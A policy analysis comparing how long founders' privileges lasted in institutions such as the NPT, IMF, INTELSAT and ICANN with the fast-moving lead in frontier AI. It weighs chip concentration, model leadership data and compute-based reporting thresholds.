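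Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted the central idea of the book he was reviewing, that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind their most powerful members. Later events gave him some support. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear new cases after December 2019. Hallaert recounts this in *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil*, and thinks American officials had come to see the system their country had built as helping a challenger, China.

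Ikenberry's argument implies that a government expecting to lose its lead in AI should want lasting rules now. The American government wants very few. It may not expect to be overtaken, or it may doubt that any rule would constrain China once China was ahead.

### A fixed date and a moving standard

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 reserves nuclear-weapon status for states that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX). Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

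Each of the five nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can block any change to the 1967 cutoff date that gives them that status. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five of these states and every member that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, at the time. The treaty was to run for 25 years before members decided whether to extend it, which gave the other members one scheduled opportunity to bargain. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

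The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967. That cutoff has held for more than half a century, although it no longer describes who has nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested them since then, and Israel almost certainly has them too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that India had about 180 warheads and Britain about 225. India objected to the rule from the start and never signed the treaty, but it still can't get the recognised status that Britain has.

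The five states' veto only partly explains why the Non-Proliferation Treaty still doesn't recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state. Most members without nuclear weapons don't want to recognise more arsenals, and many would rather take the status away from the five than extend it to India. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Like the landmine ban, it went ahead without the main military powers, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

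The IAEA's founders gave early leaders in nuclear technology an advantage without tying it to a fixed date. The agency's 1956 statute reserved board seats for the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and for the most advanced member in each region that the five did not cover. The outgoing board decides which members qualify, so leaders can keep their seats for as long as they lead, and newcomers can qualify. Amendments raised the number of seats for the most advanced members from five to nine in 1973, and to ten in 1989, after China had joined the agency.

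The members that lost a privilege had received it on a different basis. The original statute listed Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal as producers of nuclear raw materials and had them share two seats by rotation, until the 1973 amendment deleted the list. The board's judgement of who is most advanced can also be political. In 1977 the board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a more developed nuclear programme but was isolated because of apartheid.

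The two designs differ mainly in how they treat an early leader that falls behind. One that keeps its lead gets similar results from both, and the United States has benefited from each. A country that fell far behind in nuclear technology could lose its designated seat on the IAEA's board, but Britain would remain a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty even if a dozen other countries built larger arsenals.

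### Votes at the International Monetary Fund

Members of the IMF vote roughly in proportion to their quotas, the sums they must contribute. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 assigned quotas totaling $8.8 billion, of which the United States had $2.75 billion, or 31 percent. The original articles required a four-fifths majority to change quotas, so the United States could block any change on its own.

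The American share fell as other economies recovered and new members joined, but the veto survived because members also raised the threshold. Amendments in 1969 and 1978 lifted the majority for the most important decisions, including general changes in quotas and later amendments to the articles, to 85 percent. European governments had wanted the first increase so that they could block decisions jointly. It also meant that the United States needed only a little over 15 percent to keep its own veto, and it now has about 16.5 percent. (As Stone's work showed, its informal influence goes well beyond its votes.)

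This veto doesn't show that an early advantage can outlast the conditions that produced it, though, because the United States still has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates, and its share of the votes is smaller than its share of world output. The other shareholders provide more useful evidence.

Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* compares each large economy's share of IMF votes with its share of world output. More than fifty years after the Second World War, Germany, Italy and Japan still had fewer votes relative to their economies than Canada, France, Britain and the United States. Lipscy calls this the "World War II effect" and finds it elsewhere too. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are the main wartime Allies, although Japan has outranked Britain and France on one common index of national power since roughly the 1970s.

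Japan's campaign for more votes shows how slowly the IMF adjusts. In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but only the fifth-largest vote, according to Stanford News Service's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*. By the end of the decade its quota share was 3.3 percentage points below what the IMF's formulas implied, Hallaert reports. Japan had become an important lender to the IMF, and other members accepted that it had a case for a larger share. But raising Japan's share meant reducing that of other members, and members had agreed to protect the developing countries' share.

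Britain, which had more votes than the formulas justified, offered to bear half the loss, and a public quarrel with France followed. The G7 countries settled the dispute in May 1990. Japan tied with Germany for second place, and Britain and France tied for fourth, so France did not drop to fifth alone. South Korea also had a good claim but got nothing, partly because Iran had asked for an increase too and creditors did not want to support both.

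The agreement narrowed the gap between Japan's share of the vote and its share of the world economy, but did not close it. Japan's economy kept growing, and by a later review in the 1990s the gap was larger than before the agreement. It eventually closed, mainly because Japan's share of the world economy shrank.

Japan then became overrepresented itself. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the fund's formula would put Japan fourth, behind China and Germany, and that the Japanese government wanted to keep existing shares. That December, members raised all quotas in the same proportion, which kept shares unchanged. In 2024 Japan still had 6.47 percent of quotas and China 6.4 percent, though China's economy was more than four times as large, according to the IMF's *Reform or Risk Irrelevance* (2024).

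The American veto helped to protect these shares. Members agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more votes, but the reform did not take effect until 2016 because the US Congress would not approve it sooner. The next review ended in early 2020 with no change, which Hallaert attributes largely to an American wish to stop China gaining influence. Voting power also depends on money as well as history. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, calculate that high-income countries hold 70 percent of the votes, and that voting power in the fund costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to their economies.

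By convention, a European leads the IMF and an American leads the World Bank. This is an informal norm that appears nowhere in the IMF's articles. Governments outside Europe and the United States have complained about it for years and have put up their own candidates, yet every managing director of the IMF since 1946 has been European.

The founders' voting power lasted much longer than their substantive rules. The fund's original job was to supervise fixed exchange rates, with the dollar convertible into gold for foreign governments. The exchange-rate rule became a burden on the United States, which had written it, but its votes in the fund did not. The United States ended convertibility in August 1971, and the system of fixed rates was gone by 1973. Seddon, in *The Fate of International Monetary Systems*, argues that whether such systems collapse suddenly or decay slowly depends on the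 leading power's choices as well as on economic shocks.

### Satellites and internet names

In 1964 the United States had nearly all of the West's satellite technology, and it used this lead to shape INTELSAT, an organisation set up for countries to jointly own a global satellite network. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, represented the United States. It initially held 61 percent of the shares and managed the system. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 percent in total, so Comsat's share could never fall below 50.6 percent. Comsat needed some support from other members to pass important decisions, but it could block them alone.

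But the founders had called these arrangements interim and had required a report by the beginning of 1969 on what should replace them. Other members used the talks to demand a larger role. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in February 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the system, and no representative could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. By the end of the decade, Comsat's share had fallen to about a quarter.

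Besides its votes, the United States could bargain with access to its rockets, since Western Europe had none that could launch a communications satellite. It agreed to launch Symphonie, a satellite built by France and West Germany, on condition that they did not operate it commercially. The condition gave the United States a short-term advantage, but it also helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which later took a large part of the commercial launch market.

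INTELSAT kept most international satellite traffic for about another decade. In 1984 the Reagan administration decided that private competitors were in the American interest, and in 1988 fibre-optic cables began to take telephone traffic across the Atlantic. Congress then pressed for privatisation, and INTELSAT became a private company in July 2001. The founding majority had lasted nine years, and INTELSAT had been an intergovernmental operator for 37 years.

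The American government kept control over internet names for longer than it had planned. The root zone, the file at the top of the naming system, tells computers where to find the servers for endings such as .com and .fr. The government had paid for much of the early network, and in 1998 it recognised ICANN, a new Californian nonprofit, as the body to manage names. The Commerce Department kept ICANN under contract, and changes to the root zone needed the department's approval. The department meant to withdraw by September 2000.

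American control of the Internet's root zone lasted another sixteen years. In 2005 the European Union and several other governments proposed more international control, and the American government refused. Lipscy quotes Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, as noting that the United States had "ultimate authority over some of the Internet's core resources" for historical reasons. Other countries could have set up a rival root zone, but then the same address might have led to different sites in different places. In a nearly pure example of Pierson's coordination effect, even countries that disliked American control stayed because a single shared system was useful to them.

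Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made the arrangement harder to defend. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced it would give up its role, but said it would not accept a replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation. Russia and China had wanted a UN body to take over. The contract expired on 1 October 2016. ICANN is still a Californian corporation, and companies, engineers, user groups and governments share in running it.

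The United States thus gave up its oversight while it was still strong enough to choose what replaced it. Ikenberry's theory fits this case better than it fits INTELSAT, where the other members got a system that the United States had not particularly wanted.

### Exporters and cyber experts

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters of nuclear technology concluded they needed common conditions for sales. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Within about two years there were fifteen. In 1978 they published guidelines, which each government applies through its own export laws.

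The group did not meet as a whole again until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme gave its members a new reason to meet. It has since grown to 48 governments, including China. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a change to the guidelines or the admission of a new member.

Buyers had no say in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's original rules, and many resented them. Many countries besides the seven founding members can now make nuclear equipment, but the group's guidelines still set the standard for most of the trade. One reason is that an exporter who joins gets a veto, which makes joining more attractive than competing from outside.

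The group has also made an exception to its rules for a favoured outsider. In 2008 the United States persuaded the other members to allow sales of civilian nuclear technology to India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's first meeting. India then asked to join, and China has been the main obstacle. China became a member almost thirty years after the founders, but it can block India because of the consensus rule they wrote.

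UN norms on cyber operations also began with a small group of governments. Russia had put the subject before the General Assembly in 1998, and in 2004 a group of experts from fifteen governments met for the first time. It failed to agree on a report. Later groups did better, and in 2015 experts from twenty governments agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the report.

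The early advantage here was a seat in the expert groups. The groups worked by consensus, so any participant could block the text. The five permanent members of the Security Council had an expert in every group, while most countries never had one. Voluntary norms suited the United States and its allies, whereas Russia and China had been asking for new binding rules.

The arrangement broke down after the next group failed to reach agreement in 2017, mainly over how the law of self-defence and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. In 2018 the General Assembly approved two processes, a new expert group that the United States proposed and a working group open to all members that Russia proposed. Both endorsed the eleven norms in 2021. The expert group then ended, while the open process continued, and in July 2025 governments agreed to make it permanent.

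The privileged seats therefore lasted about seventeen years, and the text remains in place now that they are gone. It is less clear whether the text governs anyone's conduct. In December 2015, a few months after the experts finished, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments blamed the military intelligence service of Russia, whose diplomat had chaired the first expert group.

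### When members can go elsewhere

Lipscy's theory explains why some of these bodies adjusted and others didn't. Institutions, like companies, face different amounts of competition. If members can easily get what they need elsewhere, a dissatisfied member can threaten to leave, and the institution has to adjust or lose importance. If they can't, the institution can ignore dissatisfied members for decades and remain important.

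This is hard to test because institutions differ in many ways besides how much competition they face. Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* therefore compares the IMF with the World Bank, which have the same members and very similar internal rules but do different work. Almost any government or charity can give development aid, as the World Bank does, but few countries could build a lender that stops financial crises, as the IMF does, from scratch. Such a lender needs a great deal of money at short notice, confidential information about its members' finances, and enough members to share the blame for unpopular loan conditions.

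Japan asked both the World Bank and the IMF for more votes in the 1980s and threatened to withhold money from both. It succeeded much faster at the bank. By 1986 it was the bank's second-largest shareholder, slightly ahead of West Germany, and was paying almost 19 percent of the current funding for the bank's programme for the poorest countries, as the Los Angeles Times' *Global Cheapskates* reported that year. At the IMF it did not share second place until 1990. The comparison is useful because the same country made the same complaint to nearly the same governments.

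China's experience fits Lipscy's theory less well. Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) finds that the World Bank's shareholding reviews in 2015 and 2020 barely altered the balance of power, so a body with plenty of competitors has resisted change too. China sought a larger role in the Asian Development Bank, which the United States resisted, and then led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Lipscy's theory implies that the older banks should adjust or decline now that China has used an alternative. They have done neither to any great extent, although a decade may be too short to tell.

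The IMF may also be easier to replace than Lipscy assumed. Hallaert cites economists who argue that the Chinese central bank's agreements to swap currencies with other countries will provide a safety net to rival the IMF's.

A threat to leave can also fail. In 1926 Brazil demanded a permanent seat on the council of the League of Nations, did not get one, and left for good. The United States withdrew from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, expecting its departure to speed up reform, but serious reform came only in 1999. When it threatened to withdraw its money from the International Fund for Agricultural Development, however, it got voting rules it preferred. A threat works only if the other members need what the dissatisfied member would take away, which is fairly easy to judge in advance when that is money but not when it is prestige.

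### The cases together, and those that are missing

| Case | Early advantage | What protected it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Recognised status for five nuclear powers | A fixed date, and a veto over amendments for each of the five | Since 1970 | Still in force |
| IAEA board | Seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology | The outgoing board chooses who qualifies | Since 1957 | Still in force, with more seats |
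| IMF | 31 percent of the first quotas for the United States, and large shares for its allies | An American veto over changes in quotas | Since 1945 | Still in force, with smaller shares |
| INTELSAT | 61 percent for the United States | A cap on latecomers' shares | Majority from 1964 to 1973 | A planned renegotiation, then competition and privatisation in 2001 |
| Internet naming | American approval of changes to the root zone | A contract, and the difficulty of running a rival system | 1998 to 2016 | The American government gave it up |
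| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Early exporters wrote the guidelines | Consensus on rules and new members | Since 1975 | Still in force, with 48 members |
| UN cyber norms | Seats in small expert groups | Limited membership and consensus | 2004 to 2021 | A rival process open to all states |

The advantages that have lasted longest are mostly ones that nobody can remove without the holder's consent. The cyber groups also worked by consensus, but this did not protect them, because the General Assembly could vote for another process. A veto within a body is of little use if the other members can take the subject elsewhere. Moving a discussion among diplomats was much easier than moving a fund with hundreds of billions of dollars would be.

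The United States still leads in most of these fields, so the length of its advantage may reflect its current strength as well as its early start. Britain and France are better tests of whether early advantage persists, because both have kept a status they would be unlikely to get if governments designed these institutions today. Japan's quota is a milder example of the same thing.

Seven cases are also too few to support a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. Comparisons of this kind usually include institutions that survived, such as the IMF, and seldom include those that failed early or that governments planned but never built. This may make early advantage seem to last longer than it usually does.

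Some of the missing cases involve very large early leads. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the authority was never created. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review of three books on the history of technology, describes an earlier campaign for international control of aviation, including an international air force to keep the peace, which also failed. In both fields states ended up with much more modest oversight, including the IAEA. A study that begins with the IAEA in 1957 counts a success for early leaders but omits the larger plan that failed eleven years earlier.

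The same bias can affect proposals for AI. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists 49 proposals for new AI bodies and 35 existing examples that people commonly cite as models, such as the UN's climate panel and ICANN. It also suggests 24 less familiar examples, and warns that analogies with organisations set up decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed.

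A fairer comparison would start with every institution that governments founded in a given period, including those that no longer exist, and record when each founder's privilege ended. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni has done part of this work by tracing intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815. She found that more than a third had ceased to exist by 2015. Her count covers only whole organisations, so it would miss a case like INTELSAT in 1973, where the founder lost its majority but the organisation continued.

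## Whether AI's speed and concentration change the comparison

The founders of the older institutions either kept their lead for decades or lost it slowly. In frontier AI, no model since GPT-4 is known to have led for much more than three months. Control of the chips the models depend on has changed far less, and is the part of AI that most resembles the older cases.

### How quickly the lead changes hands

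The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's calculation, GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models had taken first place by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The number of leader changes makes leadership look less stable than it was. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and a company's new model often overtook its own earlier one. By Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI's models held first place for more than 90 percent of the time between September 2024 and June 2026, and Google's for about six weeks in total. But rivals were close behind. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0,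 against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

Open-weight models trail by a similar amount. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months if matching the older leader within statistical error counts as catching up, or six if an open-weight model must score higher. The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies don't release all of their best models. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

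Lawmakers are slower than that but have moved faster than the diplomats who negotiated most of the older treaties. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and California made such frameworks compulsory two years later. The bill took less than nine months, from 7 January to 29 September 2025, by the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature 23 years after the first nuclear test, and the eleven cyber norms came 17 years after Russia's first UN resolution on cyber security.

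This comparison makes AI rule-making look faster than it generally is, because California needed no other government's consent and no treaty requires a safety framework. The European Union, which has to satisfy 27 governments, took longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the law will take full effect only in 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Even California took two years, about fifteen times the median lead on the index.

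### Who controls the chips

The supply of leading AI chips depends on very few companies. ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which it worked on for about two decades before chip makers used them in volume. Outside China, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. A typical model spends seven weeks in first place, but a newcomer probably couldn't replace ASML or TSMC even in seven years.

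In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues tracked the location and ownership of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. Companies' share rose from around 40 percent in 2019 to around 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners may disclose less than American ones.

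According to a newer Epoch AI estimate that covers more of the market, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI names Google as the largest owner. First place on the capabilities index changed more than ten times over the same period.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives its estimates in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimates cover research, training and running finished models.

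| Developer | Computing power used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
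| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own data centres |

OpenAI increased its computing power about seventeenfold in two years while owning very little of it. Renting therefore lets a developer expand quickly, but it also makes the developer dependent on the companies that own the hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, and Anthropic rents from Google, a direct competitor.

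Renting on this scale is also expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI puts the owners' capital spending on AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. According to the same analysis, though, the five developers in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so concentration should not be overstated. A rival with enough money could in principle rent some of the rest.

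More companies can train strong models than can make the chips. By June 2026, nine developers had released a model that scored above GPT-5 or within about a point of it. Five were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek). Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, have trailed both groups.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, measured concentration by the share of each year's recorded training computation used for the largest model. In 2020 GPT-3 accounted for 46 percent, so at most two developers could have trained models at that scale. In 2022 Google's Minerva accounted for 15 percent, so up to six could have. Kumar and Manning expect the number of developers at the largest scale to keep growing.

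### Why speed might hasten lock-in

A small group can settle on a convention quickly. Five developers form ten pairs that might disagree, while twenty form 190. The White House accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures within days, and a developer founded next year will find it already in place. Chip owners could spread a norm further by writing it into their rental contracts, which would bind developers that had no part in setting it.

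More worryingly, an early lead in AI could grow by itself, because the developer with the best model can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. If that speeds up research enough, rivals may never catch up, and the leader could keep its preferred norms in place indefinitely. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* feared this kind of acceleration.

However, faster research alone would not lengthen a lead in months. Suppose two developers progress at the same speed whenever they have equally good models, and one is four months ahead. The second will reach every level four months after the first, however fast both are going. But the gap in capability would grow as progress sped up. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since September 2024, so a four-month lead at that pace is just under 5 points. If AI doubled the pace, the same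 lead would be more than 9 points.

The lead will grow only if the first developer has an advantage that the second can't get by waiting, such as more chips or a model it keeps to itself. Public data doesn't show a rapidly growing lead. The rise of 14 points a year has been roughly steady, whereas strong compounding should make it accelerate. The lag of open-weight models grew from three months to four between Epoch's two estimates, but the change is small and the estimates are rough. Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the frontier despite having far less computing power.

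This is only partly reassuring. The index measures models that companies have tested in public, so a leader could be compounding its advantage with a model that nobody outside has seen. An index point also isn't a fixed amount of research, so if each point is harder to gain than the last, a straight line could hide real acceleration.

Chips may limit how far the lead can compound. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its models. An AI system that designs experiments ten times as fast still has to wait for chips to run them. If chips are the bottleneck, AI systems that do research would help the developers that already have the most computing power, and the companies that rent it to them would share the advantage.

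### Why speed might make early norms obsolete

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri draws nearly the opposite lesson from the pace of AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri argues that governments gain little by giving up safety rules to stay ahead, because AI capabilities spread within months.

Abiri, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If so, the leader also has little time to turn its practices into norms before others can influence them. But on Epoch's index, Chinese models always trailed by at least four months, so the gap did not close.

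Open-weight models are a bigger problem for norms agreed among a few firms. OpenAI reserved Astra's most dangerous cyber abilities for a small group of testers, but a rival can undo much of the effect by publishing a model with similar abilities. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A developer can't take back such a model once people have downloaded it. With a lag of six to seven months, restraint by the leading companies would give defenders about half a year to prepare.

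Rules can go out of date even if everyone follows them. A test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may fail to do so next year because every model passes it, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. A rule based on numbers is easier to check for this problem than one based on tests.

### A reporting rule based on training computation

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government whenever they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this requirement as revoked, but California and New York later put the same number in their laws.

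Whom the rule covers changes as developers use more computation and need less of it to reach a given level of ability. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the computation used for frontier models. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The table uses the low end of both ranges and assumes that the largest training run just reaches the threshold when the rule begins.

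| Years after the rule begins | Largest training run | Reporting threshold | Operations needed to match the first model covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At first only the leader has to report. A developer training at a tenth of the leader's scale crosses the threshold after about 20 months, and one at a hundredth after about 40. So the rule gradually reaches smaller developers, as Ball warned such thresholds would.

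Meanwhile, the rule stops covering the capability that prompted it. After two years, a developer could match the first reported model with about a ninth of the threshold, without having to report it. If efficiency improved 60 times a year, a developer could do this after one year with a sixtieth.

Legislators would have to raise the threshold fourfold every year to keep covering the same number of developers, but cut it to a third every year to keep covering the same capability. After two years the two thresholds would be 144 times apart, so a single threshold could not achieve both aims.

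Real models already show the problem. Epoch's very uncertain estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out less than nine months later with almost the same index score and an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a seventh as many. If the estimates are right, DeepSeek's model falls just below the European threshold of 10²⁵, and neither model reaches California's. Grok 4 scored lower than both but used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would be well above the line. (California's law also counts computation from later fine-tuning, and it applies to a developer once any of its models qualifies, so OpenAI could be covered through another model.)

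Kumar and Manning made a fuller forecast of how many models would cross each threshold. They projected that total AI computing would grow about fourfold a year, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Public models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
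|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These are models, not companies, and California's revenue test would exempt some of their developers from the state's heaviest duties. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This threshold would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which keeps the burden on developers near the frontier. But it would have missed DeepSeek-V4-Pro by an even wider margin than the fixed European threshold did.

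Developers can also stay under a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* describes several methods, such as building on parts of existing models or letting a finished model use more computation on each answer. None of the threshold rules it surveys counts the computation a finished model uses to answer. Brookings reports a related criticism of California's law, that a developer might stop just short of 10²⁶ operations to avoid the law's duties. The largest developers would probably rather write a report than train a weaker model, so companies near the threshold seem more likely to be tempted.

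Legislators have left room to update the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to National Law Review. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. France and Germany have pressed it to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Efficiency gains would be a reason to lower it instead.

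By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was therefore already out of date on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

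The case partly supports both arguments. The number 10²⁶ outlasted the order that introduced it, probably because later drafters found it convenient to reuse, which looks like a mild form of lock-in. But its effect changes every year even if nobody edits it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "drift" for this kind of change, in which circumstances alter what a policy does while its text stays the same. Checking only whether the text of an AI norm had lasted would miss drift.

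### What carries over from the older institutions

Blocking power carries over to AI most clearly in chips. The American and Dutch governments can withhold leading chips and the machines that make them, although no country has a formal veto over AI norms like the American veto at the IMF. So far the two governments have used this power mainly against China, and not to spread safety norms.

A lack of alternatives also protected several of the older arrangements, such as American control of internet names. A developer that can't get leading chips has few alternatives either, but a customer who dislikes a closed model's terms can download an open-weight model that is several months behind. A norm attached to chips would therefore probably last longer than one attached to models. It might not last forever, since export controls give China a reason to build its own chips, much as American launch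 conditions gave Europe a reason to build Ariane.

Companies own most AI computing power, whereas governments own nuclear warheads and hold the votes at the IMF. A government that accepts an AI norm therefore still has to get companies to follow it. A company can also lose its privileges in ways that a state rarely does. For example, SpaceX bought xAI within a few years of xAI's founding, while France has kept its permanent seat on the UN Security Council through two new constitutions.

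Nuclear technology also spread much more slowly than AI. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, nineteen years after the United States, whereas Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could use a fixed date to define its privileged members because few other states were about to acquire nuclear weapons. A list of the AI developers that had reached GPT-5's level by the end of 2025 would have been out of date by the following summer.

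AI models are harder to count than warheads or votes because a model is a file that its holder can copy. Chips are the nearest thing to a countable object in frontier AI, so many verification proposals rely on them, but efficiency gains weaken this method. *The Closing Window* warns that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that controls on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. Training is still far from that point, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year or less.
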